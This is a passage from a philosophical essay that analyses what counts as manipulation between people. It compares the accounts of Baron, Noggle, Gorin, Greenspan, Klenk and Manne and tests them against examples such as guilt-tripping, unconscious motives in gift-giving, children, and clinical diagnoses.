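The verdict on Tonya can change depending on what she would do if she learned that her tears had no effect on Irving. If she would still cry, she isn't crying to keep him there. If she would stop and try something else, she probably is, even if she tells herself otherwise, and she starts to look like Hansel.

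Tonya's motives could also be mixed. Perhaps she has held back her tears all day at work and could do so now, but cries partly because it is a relief and partly to get Irving to stay. Her grief is real, but she also aims to keep him there, and there is no good reason to require that this be her only aim. Whether she manipulates him then depends on her concern for him. If she tells him through her tears that a neighbour has offered to come over and that he should feel free to go, she probably isn't manipulating him. It looks worse if she keeps quiet about the neighbour. She might also form the aim partway through, if she starts crying about her sister, sees Irving put down his bag, and goes on a little longer than she otherwise would have.

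### Defeating and outweighing the presumption

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Baron a version of the common view that there is a presumption against manipulation, which circumstances can defeat or other reasons can outweigh. When the presumption is defeated, the manipulation is not wrong at all. The encyclopedia suggests playing on an audience's emotions in a drama, and misdirection in games and sport, as examples.

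In practice, the difference is whether the influencer should look for another method. It would be absurd to tell a footballer that he should have avoided using a feint to get past a defender if he could. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. He may well be right to do so, but it would have been better to help her some other way.

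Liam Moore, in his 2016 review of the collection, instead describes Baron's view as being that the manipulative act is the means and gets its moral status from its end. This fits her acceptance that manipulation can be ethical, but it leaves out the presumption. If the end alone determined the act's moral status, Irving would have no reason to prefer an equally effective honest way of helping Tonya.

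Baron's moral view is not easy to combine with her mental element. If manipulators by definition show too little concern for others as agents, it is hard to see how there could ever be nothing wrong with manipulation. The footballer seems to give the defender all the concern he owes him, since the defender agreed to play a game that includes feints. That suggests that the feint isn't manipulation. Similarly, if the host was right to frighten her drunk guest into staying the night, it is unclear in what sense she showed too little concern. Even the legal notion of recklessness has this feature. In English law it covers only risks that are unreasonable to take, so a surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation because it is the patient's only hope isn't reckless.

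Criminal law also offers a possible solution, because it separates intent from justification. A woman who deliberately breaks an attacker's arm intends to injure him, but she can still be justified because she was defending herself. Baron could similarly say that "too little concern" means less than people normally owe each other when they try to change each other's minds. The footballer and the host both show too little concern in this sense, but the footballer has the defender's agreement and the host has a very good reason.

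This reading would help with the problem that the host example raised for Baron's 2003 account, since it judges the host's method by a normal standard and not by what was best in the circumstances. It would also give Baron a reply to Shlomo Cohen, who denies that manipulation is typically bad. Someone who gently puts a nervous guest at ease needn't fall below the normal standard, so Baron could deny that they are manipulating the guest. But the reading works only if someone can say what the normal standard is.

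### Defining manipulation or explaining blame?

In law, a mental element can be part of what defines an offence, and it can also help explain why the offender deserves blame. Perhaps the attempt condition only helps explain why manipulators deserve blame. "Manipulate" would then be like "kill". A driver who fatally hits someone by accident has still killed him, though she may be blameless. Likewise, people could manipulate without any aim, and their aims would matter only when we decide whether to blame them. But someone who takes the wrong umbrella home by mistake hasn't stolen it, and if "manipulate" is like "steal", manipulation requires the aim.

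In the same collection, Allen Wood defends a view that would make "manipulate" more like "kill". As Harrison presents it, Wood defines coercion and manipulation by what they do to the victim, so there can be coercion without a coercer and manipulation without a manipulator. Baron objects that it is more natural to call coercion without a coercer "force". In support of Baron, Harrison compares a barking dog that makes someone cross the road with a person who threatens him. The dog may restrict his freedom as much as the person does, but only the person wrongs him and robs him of dignity. Harrison thinks this is because only the person coerces him.

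This comparison doesn't settle the matter, because Wood could accept everything Harrison says about dignity and still hold that both cases involve coercion but only one involves wrongdoing. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of nudges has the same limitation. Passengers on a crowded subway train can't help bumping into each other, but Jones deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door so that the rival will be late for his interview. Jones's intention makes his bump much worse than an accidental one, but both are still bumps.

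Better evidence comes from cases in which someone has a manipulative aim but deserves little blame, or the reverse. A four-year-old who cries on purpose to get a second biscuit is manipulating her grandfather, but we hardly blame her for it. The encyclopedia suggests that childhood and some personality disorders may reduce people's blame for manipulative behaviour, but that it would be counterintuitive to say that such people can't manipulate. By contrast, when Irving can't be bothered to change the subject at dinner, he deserves some blame for what happens to Tonya's plans, but he hasn't manipulated her. If the attempt condition only explained blame, we would expect to use "manipulate" in these cases according to how much we blame the person, but we use it according to what the person is trying to do.

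The attempt condition therefore seems to be part of the definition, at least when we ask whether one person has manipulated another. The blame depends more on the other half of Baron's mental element. Wanting Tonya to cancel her course isn't wrong in itself, since Irving also wanted that when he was worried about her safety. When he wants her help with his move, we blame him for caring so little about how he gets it.

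## What makes an attempt to steer inappropriate

Most attempts to steer people are innocent. A doctor tries to get a patient to finish her antibiotics, and a boy tries to make his sister laugh. The attempt condition covers these as well as Irving's guilt trips, so an account of manipulation needs a further condition that excludes the doctor and the boy. Baron's is that the influencer has too little concern for the other person as an agent. Other philosophers have looked for the fault in the state of mind the influencer tries to produce, in the influencer's grounds for choosing a method, or in the terms on which the two people deal with each other.

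### Moving people away from their ideals

Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, with norms that determine their ideal settings. In 1996 he defined acting manipulatively as "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate these norms". Since hardly anyone's settings are ideal to begin with, he adds that the manipulator must be trying to make them worse.

Each lever has its own norms. Ideally, people attend only to beliefs that are true and relevant to the matter at hand. Their strongest desire should be to do what they think they have most reason to do. Their emotions should fit the situation and make each thing stand out only as much as it matters.

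This last norm explains how people can manipulate each other without saying anything false. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is worried that her employer may lay people off. She and her partner Jack are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack brings up her job so that she will be too anxious to stand up to him. Her anxiety may be reasonable, but it has nothing to do with the holidays, and Jack is trying to make it influence that decision more than it should.

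Claudia Mills had proposed something similar in a 1995 article on politics. Gorin's *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* quotes her as saying that a manipulator tries to influence what people believe and want by giving them "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound", and knows they are bad. Her description fits a councillor who knows burglaries are falling but describes one horrible burglary at every meeting to win support for a curfew.

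Noggle thinks his account and Mills's are nearly the same where beliefs are concerned, but that hers misses cases in which nobody offers any reasons. In Gorin's example, someone tries to get an ex-smoker smoking again by smoking in front of him, leaving cigarettes where he will find them, and putting him under stress. The ex-smoker hasn't heard any argument for smoking and doesn't believe there is one.

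Gorin also finds a tension in Mills's description. Mills says that a manipulator "judges reasons and arguments not by their quality but by their efficacy". But anyone who cares only about efficacy will use a good reason whenever it works better than a bad one. Such a person doesn't care whether the resulting state of mind is good or bad, which is different from trying to produce a bad one.

Noggle's definition is too narrow because it requires the former. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a school cafeteria manager who gets pupils to eat healthily by arranging the food so that they reach for the salad without thinking. Klenk counts this as manipulation, though not everyone would. The manager isn't trying to make the pupils choose badly, and would presumably be glad if they chose the salad for good reasons. At most, he accepts their thoughtlessness as a side effect. Irving, who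 kept talking about floods without caring whether the danger was real, is a less disputed example of the same problem.

### Whose standard counts?

People disagree about what is relevant and about how much fear or anger a situation calls for, so Noggle has to say whose view of the ideals matters. He considers three options. The first is to use the correct standard, but he doubts that there always is one, and nobody has a procedure for finding it. The second is to use the target's own standard, which he mentions but doesn't pursue, probably rightly. A nervous passenger may think terror is the proper response to flying, but a friend who calms her down is not manipulating her just because he leaves her less afraid than she thinks she should be.

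Noggle chooses the influencer's own standard, partly because of the comparison with lying. Otherwise, he argues, people could act manipulatively by asserting something they believed to be true and relevant. A note in *Interpersonal Manipulation* cites Jason Hanna for the opposite view, that the relevant norms are the objective ones.

Suppose Tonya wants to buy a flat next to a phone mast. Irving is convinced that masts cause cancer, and he describes a neighbour's illness so vividly that she takes fright and pulls out. The mast is harmless. Irving acted manipulatively by the correct standard, because he tried to give Tonya an emotion that falls short of the ideal. By his own standard, though, he was trying to make her as afraid as she ought to be. When Tonya learns the truth, she may be furious with him for frightening her, but it would be odd for her to accuse him of manipulating her if he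 was as frightened as she was.

Now suppose an estate agent tells her the same story. He thinks masts are safe, but he wants her to buy a more expensive flat across town. Years later, engineers discover that this particular mast was dangerous. By the correct standard, he was steering her towards a fear that the facts justified. But he was certainly trying to manipulate her, and the fear he gave her was appropriate only by luck, so this version supports the influencer's standard, as the first did.

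Other consequences of that standard are harder to accept. Noggle concludes that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears is not acting manipulatively, because he thinks the fears are justified. The same goes for children who sulk because they honestly believe their wishes matter more than other people's. Noggle doesn't excuse the racist, and suggests that the sincere racist may be worse than someone who only pretends to hold such views. When Gillian Brock raised the case of a sincere advertiser who uses non-rational methods, Noggle replied that the advertiser's sincerity means this isn't manipulation, just as someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying.

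The comparison is less helpful here than it was for the estate agent. The flat-earther simply tells people what he thinks, so once we know he believes it, we can't fault his honesty. We object to the advertiser's method. He could believe every word he says about his product and still sell it by playing on customers' loneliness.

Anne Barnhill gives a similar case, which Klenk (2021) quotes in *(Online) manipulation* as an example of manipulation that isn't hidden. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend together, he repeatedly tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she should, for worrying them so much. She cancels the trip. Mike was only trying to make her feel as guilty as he thought she should, so on Noggle's definition he wasn't acting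 manipulatively.

If Janice's guilt is excessive, the correct standard gives the more plausible verdict on Mike, but by the same standard we would also have to condemn Irving for his honest mistake about the mast. It is better to distinguish them by how they try to change someone's mind. We can imagine that Irving would be happy for Tonya to ask an engineer, whereas Mike keeps repeating himself until Janice gives in. No standard for the resulting emotion, whether the influencer's or the correct one, captures that difference. The influencer's standard is the right one for deciding whether someone is trying to lead another person astray, but there are other improper ways to steer people.

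### Influence that does not track reasons

Gorin describes manipulation as "a process of interpersonal influence that fails to track reasons". He contrasts manipulators with people who persuade others rationally and for the right motives. Such a person wants her listener to be convinced for the right reasons. If she notices halfway through that her argument is unsound, she will typically stop even if he is going along with it, whereas a manipulator would carry on.

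Gorin distinguishes several ways in which influence can fail to track reasons. Often the manipulator doesn't believe that the target has any good reason to do what he wants, as when someone tempts a recovering alcoholic to drink so that she will lose a promotion. But sometimes the target does have good reasons, and they are incidental to the manipulator's plan. Gorin imagines planning to tell someone an outrageous lie in two months. To gain her trust, he spends those months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments. She has good reason to accept them, but he wouldn't offer them if he knew that she would believe the lie without them.

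Paternalistic manipulators, by contrast, care whether the target has good reasons. In another of Gorin's examples, Mildred has dementia and an infection, and her son Nathaniel can't persuade her to go to hospital. She often mistakes him for his dead father, whom she would obey. He waits until she calls him by his father's name and then, posing as his father, asks her to go. Nathaniel is moved by the reasons for treating the infection, but he chooses his method purely because it will work.

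The most striking case for Gorin's view involves only good arguments. Jacques believes that without God, life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James stands to inherit his money. James finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, who thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. Gorin says that James manipulated Jacques, although he didn't present a bad argument as a good one or interfere with Jacques's reasoning. Noggle could reply that James does try to lead Jacques astray, because he relies on Jacques's belief about the meaning of life, which James thinks is false. But James may have no opinion about the meaning of life, and he still seems to manipulate Jacques if he doesn't care whether Jacques has any reason to die.

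Plenty of honest people don't care much about the reasons of those they influence, which is a difficulty for Gorin. *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives the example of a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine. He need not care about the ends of everyone who walks past, and his only motive may be his salary. A barrister who gives a jury sound arguments for acquittal may likewise be thinking only of winning. Neither seems to be manipulating anyone.

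Gorin presents failure to track reasons as at least a necessary condition of manipulation, so these people don't refute him, but they do show that his account is incomplete. He could say that the barrister wouldn't use a bad argument even if she knew the jury would fall for it, whereas James would presumably have used anything that worked. This seems right, but it changes the test from whether she wants the jury to reach a reasonable verdict to how she chooses her means.

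Massimo Renzo also connects manipulation with failing to track reasons, and both he and Gorin have written about influences that are hard to avoid. A surgeon has to describe the risks of an operation somehow, and patients are more likely to agree if she says that 90 percent survive than if she says that 10 percent die. Gorin thinks that a doctor who picks the wording for its effect manipulates her patient, even if she leaves out nothing relevant. Some defenders of such methods reply that any wording would have influenced the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that being unable to avoid some non-rational influence doesn't make it legitimate to use such influence on purpose, and it credits Renzo with a similar argument. If two surgeons used the same words, one because they came to mind first and the other because they make patients more likely to agree, only the second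 would be trying to steer the patient with them.

### Inducing a mistake

In his 2025 book, Noggle defends a simpler idea, that manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a false belief, an unfitting emotion, or weakness of will, in which people act against their own better judgment. Including weakness of will lets his account cover pressure. Suppose Tonya decides that she should go on her diving course whatever Irving says. He sulks for a week, and she cancels because she badly wants the sulking to stop, though she still thinks she ought to go. Irving has got her to do something she herself considers a mistake, without tricking her into believing anything.

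The idea builds on Noggle's 1996 paper, which treats temptation as an attempt to make people most want to do something they don't think they have most reason to do. It also gives trickery and pressure something in common, which Rudinow's definition didn't. Because it concerns how the influence works, it can explain, without a list of forbidden techniques, why only some sulking is manipulative.

However, giving in to pressure isn't always a mistake. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Mark is a terrible cook who takes rejection badly, and he tells his wife Carola to eat the lunch he has made or he will hurt himself. If she believes him, eating it may be the most sensible thing she can do, and she may do it without weakness of will. Mark is still a standard example of an emotional blackmailer. One could reply that he is coercing Carola rather than manipulating her, because he has left her no acceptable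 alternative. But if he threatened only to be miserable all afternoon, she would have an acceptable alternative, and eating might still be wiser.

An example by Krstić and Saville, which Klenk retells, raises the problem without any threat. During the Second World War, Japanese propagandists promised good treatment to Black American soldiers who defected. They expected those soldiers to see through the promise, but hoped the white soldiers wouldn't know that their Black comrades had seen through it. In the example, the Americans would fight only if everyone knew that nobody would defect, and everyone knew that everyone knew it. A little uncertainty was enough to destroy this shared knowledge, even among soldiers who weren't racist but suspected that others were. The army withdrew the Black units, as the propagandists had wanted. Some soldiers no doubt had prejudices that led them into error.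 But a soldier who became more cautious only because he was unsure what his comrades thought was not obviously making a mistake.

### Unfair terms

Patricia Greenspan argued in 2003 that the problem with manipulation is the terms on which people deal with each other. We constantly let other people's reactions affect us, as when we laugh along with friends or take a colleague's alarm as a sign that something is wrong. This gives others some power over our choices, and manipulators abuse it by "taking more than one's fair share of power over the other party's choice situation", which she compares to price-fixing.

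One of her examples is a boss who always describes the unpleasant jobs he hands out as alternatives to even worse ones he might have assigned. In a variant that a student reported to her, the employees also had to talk as if they had volunteered. The boss has made it impossible to discuss openly who is doing what for whom, even if he deceives nobody and the employees are right to accept the jobs. They have to treat him as a benefactor when he is giving them burdens, and they seem ungrateful if they object. It is hard to find a belief or an emotion that he is trying to distort, so the example favours Greenspan over Noggle.

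Her approach also explains why the same behaviour can be acceptable in one relationship and not in another. Students more or less expect a teacher to hide her doubts about her subject so that beginners will share her enthusiasm. A friend can draw your attention to the good things in your life when you are depressed, without telling you that he is trying to cheer you up. Such concealment would be harder to justify if the teacher or the friend were trying to sell something.

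But unfairness would be both too broad and too narrow as a definition of manipulation. A landlord who openly doubles the rent of a tenant with nowhere else to go takes unfair advantage of his power over her choices, but he isn't manipulating her. And Greenspan herself mentions manipulation that isn't unfair, such as dropping hints or steering a conversation to one's favourite topic. She aims to say what is wrong with manipulation when something is wrong with it, not to define it.

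Noggle thinks that friends and lovers implicitly agree not to manipulate each other, but he doubts that people in general do. We can often catch a stranger in a lie, but to know that he has manipulated us we would need to know what he thought we ought to feel. Noggle doesn't see how people could hold each other to an agreement when breaches are so hard to detect. Yet it is wrong to manipulate strangers too. Greenspan could answer that even strangers rely on each other to some extent. She borrows Annette Baier's example of trusting a stranger in the library stacks not to attack us. But we could trust strangers not to attack us without trusting them not to play on our fears.

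### Klenk's careless manipulator

Michael Klenk takes up the suggestion that the fault lies in how manipulators choose their means. In his 2021 paper, he gives two conditions for acting manipulatively. The manipulator must be using some method to get the target to do, think or feel a particular thing, and must not care whether that method shows the target any reasons there might be for it. He puts a typical manipulator's thinking roughly like this: I want you to do something, so I will use this method, and I would have used it even if it hadn't shown you any reason to do it.

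According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to act, think or feel as their reasons recommend, and to do so because they recognise those reasons. A picture or a display of emotion can reveal reasons, just as an argument can, so a charity that chooses a photograph because it shows donors what a famine is like isn't manipulating them.

The second condition is about the method. A father may know that his small daughter has an excellent reason to wear her coat and may want her to wear it for that reason. But if he gets her into it by whatever trick is quickest, without caring whether the trick helps her see that it is cold, he is manipulating her. Klenk accepts this conclusion. He doesn't think calling something manipulation implies it is bad, and he suspects that parents often manipulate young children permissibly.

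Klenk's later statement of the view, in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), is that manipulators "ultimately choose their means of influence because it is effective" in getting someone to believe, feel or desire something, "and not because it reveals reasons to the manipulatee". He calls this negligence, though not in the legal sense. His example, Iago, plans every move against Othello with great care and is negligent only in not caring whether Othello sees the reasons there are, so long as Othello does what he wants.

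This explains the difference between Mike and Irving well. Mike would have kept telling Janice how frightened her parents were whether or not this helped her see any reason to stay at home. Irving would have tried something else if he had realised that his story was only confusing Tonya. Both believed that the emotion they were producing was appropriate, so we couldn't distinguish them by their view of the ideals.

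### In what sense manipulation can be unintentional

Klenk's 2021 and 2022 definitions of manipulation both include the aim that the attempt condition requires, although he says that manipulation can be unintentional and *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls for a shift in attention from what manipulators intend to what they fail to intend. The 2021 definition begins with that aim. The 2022 version keeps it, since nobody can choose a means for its effectiveness in getting someone to feel something without wanting that person to feel it.

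The manipulator can lack the further intention that Noggle requires, to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short. Klenk is thinking of people who sulk, charm or pressure others because they are driven by a need to get their own way, perhaps without knowing it. They may be very good at this without having planned it. They also need not be aware of disregarding anyone's reasons, since he says in the 2021 paper that the thought "I would have used it anyway" need not be conscious. So "unintentional" here means without a scheme or the intention to lead anyone astray, though the manipulator can still be trying to get something from the other person.

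We can check this with the version of Irving who couldn't be bothered to stop talking about his drowned friend at dinner. He disregarded Tonya's reasons about as completely as anyone could. But he didn't want her to do, think or feel anything, so he doesn't meet Klenk's first condition. Klenk therefore has to agree with Baron that Irving wasn't manipulating her.

*Interpersonal Manipulation* also has a more technical definition, which doesn't mention an aim. It consists of two conditional statements:

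- If the method hadn't revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
- If the influencer had chosen a given method, that method would have revealed reasons to the target.

Someone manipulates if and only if at least one of these statements is false of them. The definition still assumes an aim, because it is about people choosing a method for getting someone to do something. But the second statement causes a problem. Suppose a conscientious teacher carefully chooses an example that leaves her class more confused than before. The first statement is true of her, because she would have used a different example if she had known. The second is false, because the example didn't reveal any reasons. The definition therefore implies that she manipulated her students by teaching them badly.

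Klenk adds the second statement because of people like Mr Spock, whom he imagines one could influence only by written proofs. Proofs always reveal reasons, so the first statement would always be true of anyone who used them, and it would be impossible to manipulate Spock. Klenk thinks that conclusion must be wrong. But the second statement doesn't help, because proofs make it true as well. The 2021 wording avoids both problems. The teacher doesn't disregard whether her example reveals reasons, and someone who sends Spock a proof can still disregard whether it does.

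### Small talk and a borrowed suit

Klenk's and Baron's accounts both combine an aim to steer with a lack of concern, and both allow manipulators to be unaware of what they are doing. They differ mainly in what the manipulator is unconcerned about. Klenk's manipulator is unconcerned about whether a method reveals reasons, while Baron's has *too little* concern for the other person as an agent. Saying that someone has too little concern is already a criticism, whereas Klenk's conditions could be true of someone who has done nothing wrong.

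This makes Klenk's account very broad. Suppose a woman waiting for a lift with a nervous new colleague remarks on the rain. She wants him to relax, and would have talked about football if she had thought it would work better. The rain is no reason to relax, and if she never considers whether her remark gives him one, she meets both of Klenk's conditions. Klenk might say that a friendly remark does reveal a reason to relax, namely that she is friendly. But she chose it because talking about the weather usually works, not because it reveals that reason.

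Dressing for an interview is a harder case. Irving borrows an expensive suit to interview for a programming job so that the panel will like him. He knows that the suit has nothing to do with how well he writes code, and he would wear it even if the panel could learn nothing about him from it. On Klenk's account, he is manipulating the panel. He may also be manipulating them on Noggle's 1996 definition, if he expects them to give his clothes more weight than he thinks clothes deserve. Most people would be surprised to hear that dressing up for an interview is manipulative.

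Klenk anticipates this objection. He grants that very many economic transactions count as manipulative, because sellers aren't trying to reveal buyers' reasons to them. He sees no problem in this, since manipulative conduct can be unobjectionable. He is also willing to treat coercion as a kind of manipulation, with force and a loss of agency added. On that view, Cody could be manipulating Valerie when he demands her money.

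This is consistent, but it has a drawback. When Tonya tells Irving that he manipulated her, she is usually complaining, and she expects him to deny it or apologise. If manipulation included small talk and borrowed suits, he could agree without admitting any fault. We could still ask which manipulation is objectionable, but that is much the same question as what makes an attempt to steer inappropriate. However, Klenk's account handles the man who sends Tonya a new argument every morning better than the idea of excess does. On Klenk's account, the man is not manipulating her if he chooses his arguments because they show her real reasons, though he is still a nuisance.

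Baron can say that Irving's suit doesn't show too little concern for the panel as agents. Its members expect candidates to dress up, can allow for it, and probably did the same as applicants. It would be different if he wore a school's tie because the chair of the panel went there, when he never did himself. Baron's account can distinguish the suit from the tie. Klenk's treats them alike, since Irving wears both because they work. On that account, it takes a separate moral judgment to conclude that only the tie is objectionable.

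However, Baron then needs a standard for how much concern is enough. Greenspan's fair terms could help provide one. Interviewers and candidates understand that everyone will try to look good, and colleagues who chat about the weather understand that none of them is really interested in it. How much concern we owe people when we try to change their minds would then depend partly on what we can fairly expect of each other in that relationship. Unfair terms are a poor definition of manipulation, but they could still help explain this one part of Baron's definition.

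Expectations alone would be too lenient a standard. If everyone in Janice's family uses guilt to get their way, and Janice does it to her parents as often as they do it to her, then Mike is only doing what she expects. So the terms have to be fair as well as familiar. Greenspan considers a test she finds in Baier, whether people's trust would survive knowing which of their own traits the other person was relying on. She thinks this isn't enough. In her example, a professor known for her high standards finds herself in charge of a committee because her colleagues want someone else to turn down a candidate for tenure. She knows what they are doing, values her high standards and agrees with them about the candidate, but she still resents being their puppet.

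For Greenspan, the question is whether the terms themselves are fair. One sign that they aren't is that someone has to avoid discussing them openly. Irving could tell the panel that he had borrowed the suit to impress them, and they would probably laugh. If Mike told Janice that he meant to keep making her feel guilty until she cancelled her trip, she would have good reason to object, even if she had known all along.

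## Manipulating without knowing it

In "Non-Machiavellian Manipulation and the Opacity of Motive", a chapter in the same 2014 collection as Baron's, Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. The presents make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, as Manne tells the story, the gifts are plausibly a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, even though Joan isn't aware of attempting it.

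Manne had discussed a different gift in *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, which she presented at a workshop in 2012. Frank gives Jane, a new acquaintance, a pair of stolen sapphire earrings, which she likes very much. Frank stole the earrings himself and has acted wrongly, but Manne thinks his victim is the person he stole from, not Jane. Joan's relatives, unlike Jane, seem to have a complaint against the giver, even though Joan paid for the presents herself and they may love them. Their complaint seems to be about what Joan is trying to do to them. It can't be about the presents themselves, since the same presents from an aunt they saw every week would merely be lavish.

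Manne also discusses Neal, the narrator of David Foster Wallace's story "Good Old Neon". Neal says he has been a fraud all his life, because he does almost everything to win other people's admiration. He hates this and tries to stop. But when he takes up meditation, he finds himself sitting unnaturally still to impress the teacher, and when he confesses to his psychoanalyst that he is a fraud, he is also managing the analyst's opinion of him.

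Unlike Joan, who is unaware of what she is doing, Neal is actively trying not to do it. The encyclopedia quotes Manne as saying that people can "behave manipulatively despite consciously intending not to". People often act against their own resolutions without noticing. Someone who has sworn off biscuits can eat half a packet while cooking before realising it. Similarly, Neal resolves to be sincere, but a minute later he wants the analyst to find him unusually perceptive and chooses his words accordingly, which he can do without thinking of it as manipulation.

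Neal often notices that he is manipulating people and carries on anyway, out of weakness of will. These cases raise no special problem. He resembles Joan only when he doesn't realise until afterwards what he was doing.

### Intention, motive or neither

One could say that Joan unconsciously intends to make her relatives feel guilty. Suppose her presents get bigger the longer someone goes without calling, and she always mentions how much trouble she took to find them. When a niece thanks her cheerfully and shows no guilt, Joan is in a bad mood for the rest of the day. She is adjusting what she does to get a result, much as she would if she were doing it on purpose. We often credit people with intentions they aren't thinking about. A man who steps around a puddle while arguing on the phone intends to keep his feet dry, even if he can't remember the puddle afterwards.

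But the man would readily agree if we pointed this out, and Joan would not. Many philosophers think that people who do something intentionally can normally say what they are doing and why. If having an intention requires this ability, Joan may have only a motive. She wants her relatives to feel guilty, and this moves her to buy the presents, although she has never decided to make them feel guilty or worked out how. Similarly, a jealous husband may keep forgetting to pass on messages from his wife's handsome colleague. Jealousy makes him forget those messages and not others, even though he has no plan to keep the two apart.

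According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eric Cave makes a related distinction between conscious "concerns" and unconscious "non-concern motives". He argues that one kind of manipulation works by engaging motives the target isn't aware of. Manipulators could presumably have such motives too.

However, Joan may want her relatives to feel guilty without admitting it to herself, or she may just be lonely and buy presents the way other people clean the house when they are upset. Either hidden motive would explain the gifts, but if loneliness is her only motive, she isn't trying to get anything from her relatives and their guilt is a side effect. She then doesn't meet the attempt condition, and it also seems unfair to call her manipulative.

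Finally, one could deny that Joan manipulates anyone. According to the encyclopedia, people who think manipulation requires more conscious intention than Manne thinks it does can give this reply. Noggle's worry about forbidding conduct that people can't recognise in themselves gives the reply some support, and Manne accepted in 2012 that an action can seem manipulative without being so.

The relatives' likely reactions make the denial harder to believe. Tonya's relatives stopped calling her aunt manipulative once they learned that she wasn't trying to keep them at home. If Joan's relatives learned that she has never admitted to herself that she wants them to feel guilty, they might be less angry and feel sorry for her, but they would hardly conclude that she hadn't been manipulating them.

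Some philosophers would reject the demand for a yes or no. Shlomo Cohen thinks that influences resemble the clearest cases of manipulation to a greater or lesser extent. In his view, a certain kind of intention, exploiting someone's vulnerabilities and not being open about it all add to the resemblance, but no set of such features is necessary and sufficient. He could place Joan's gifts somewhere in the middle. Felicia Ackerman similarly denies that any single condition is necessary for manipulation. If she is right, the attempt condition isn't strictly necessary. But Joan isn't a good example to prove this with, because on the most natural reading of her story she does want something from her relatives.

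### An attempt that is hidden from the person making it

Manne doesn't discuss Joan in *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, but her view there best fits the idea of an unconscious intention, since she holds that manipulative behaviour is intentional even when the person doesn't see it clearly. She thinks manipulators see other people as playthings, but a man who ranks his former lovers by their looks has this attitude without manipulating anybody. On her view, a manipulative act must also be an attempt to get people to think, feel or behave in fairly specific ways.

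Her discussion of Rudinow's traveller case shows what she means by "specific". If the man at the fork doesn't care where the travellers end up, she thinks we are less likely to call him manipulative than if he wants them in Minsk in particular. In a note, she gives the example of someone who befriends a popular person and later decides to use the friendship to improve his own reputation. He has used the friend, but he is manipulating the friend only if he tries to get the friend to praise him in public, say, or if he formed the friendship for that purpose.

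On this view, a person who lacks the right kind of aim does not act manipulatively, however badly they behave. The later remark about people who consciously intend not to manipulate is compatible with this, because it leaves open what they unconsciously intend or want. Whether we call Joan's aim an intention or a motive makes little difference, as long as the motive is a desire about how her relatives feel.

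We can check this with a case where the desire is missing. Suppose Ruth sends the same presents to equally neglectful relatives. Her family has always given like this, she is just as generous to the cousins who visit every week, and she would be mortified to learn that her presents made anyone feel guilty. Her relatives feel as guilty as Joan's do, but Ruth isn't manipulating them. The simplest explanation is that Joan is trying to make people feel guilty and Ruth isn't, though one might try to explain the difference without mentioning what Joan wants, by saying that Joan keeps giving partly because her gifts tend to produce guilt.

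Joan is therefore a counterexample to theories that require manipulators to be conscious of their aims. If she thinks her relatives *ought* to feel guilty for neglecting her, she is also a counterexample to Noggle's 1996 definition, for the same reason as Mike. She isn't a counterexample to Baron's attempt condition, because it allows the aim to be unconscious.

### Children

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that children sometimes behave manipulatively when they are too young to have the complicated intentions that some theories require. A three-year-old who wants her father to carry her can fake a limp to get him to do it, but she can't intend to make him feel more pity than is appropriate, because she has no idea how much pity is appropriate.

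A hungry newborn also gets its parents to do things, but it cries because it is hungry, not to bring them. By its first birthday, it may well cry to bring someone and watch the door to see if anyone is coming. It is then trying to steer its parents, but most people still wouldn't seriously accuse it of manipulating them, probably because it can't talk and does nothing improper by crying to ask for something.

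The encyclopedia suggests that children often resort to manipulative tactics because they have no other way of getting what they want, or none that works as well. It matters which is true. The baby has no other way, but the three-year-old could have asked her father to carry her, and probably did before she started limping.

It is less clear that she shows too little concern for her father as an agent, since she barely understands that he makes his own decisions. Baron's account can include her only if people can show too little concern even when they couldn't have known better.

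### Habit and diagnosis

Adults can manipulate people out of habit. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* quotes a speech from the film *Dangerous Liaisons* in which the Marquise de Merteuil explains how she deliberately made herself a master manipulator. After coming out into society at fifteen, she learned to look cheerful while sticking a fork into the back of her hand under the table.

But suppose that by forty the Marquise flatters people automatically. If her flattery still goes mainly to those who can help her, and she switches to sympathy when it isn't working, she still has an aim. A pianist who no longer thinks about her fingers is still trying to hit the right notes. However, a habit can continue after the aim that produced it is gone. The Marquise might retire to the country and go on flattering her gardener, from whom she wants nothing, because that is how she has learned to talk. She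 isn't manipulating him, even if he is so charmed that he works late.

The same distinction helps with clinical uses of the word. The encyclopedia says that manipulativeness is often characteristic of borderline and antisocial personality disorders, and of what psychologists call the Machiavellian personality type. It quotes Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, who writes that some patients with personality disorders behave manipulatively so often and so consistently that it is "an integral part of their interpersonal style". Akarinohon's online reference article *Mental manipulation* reports a different view of borderline personality disorder from the psychologist Marsha Linehan. She thinks people often misread the behaviour of patients with this diagnosis as manipulative, when it is often not deliberate enough to count.

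If Joan manipulates her relatives, a lack of deliberation isn't enough to show that a patient isn't manipulating anyone. But Linehan's warning is still a good one, because some of these patients may not be trying to steer anybody. Suppose a patient panics whenever her favourite nurse is about to go off duty, and the nurse often stays late as a result. The nurse may feel manipulated, but the panic would affect her in much the same way whether the patient was trying to keep her there or was simply terrified of being left. Knowing that the panic is frequent and consistent doesn't help us tell which, since terror can be both.

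A diagnosis doesn't settle the question either. Two patients with the same disorder could differ in whether they want the nurse to stay, and the same patient could want it one evening and not the next. The attempt condition is useful here because it identifies what the staff would need to find out before calling someone manipulative.

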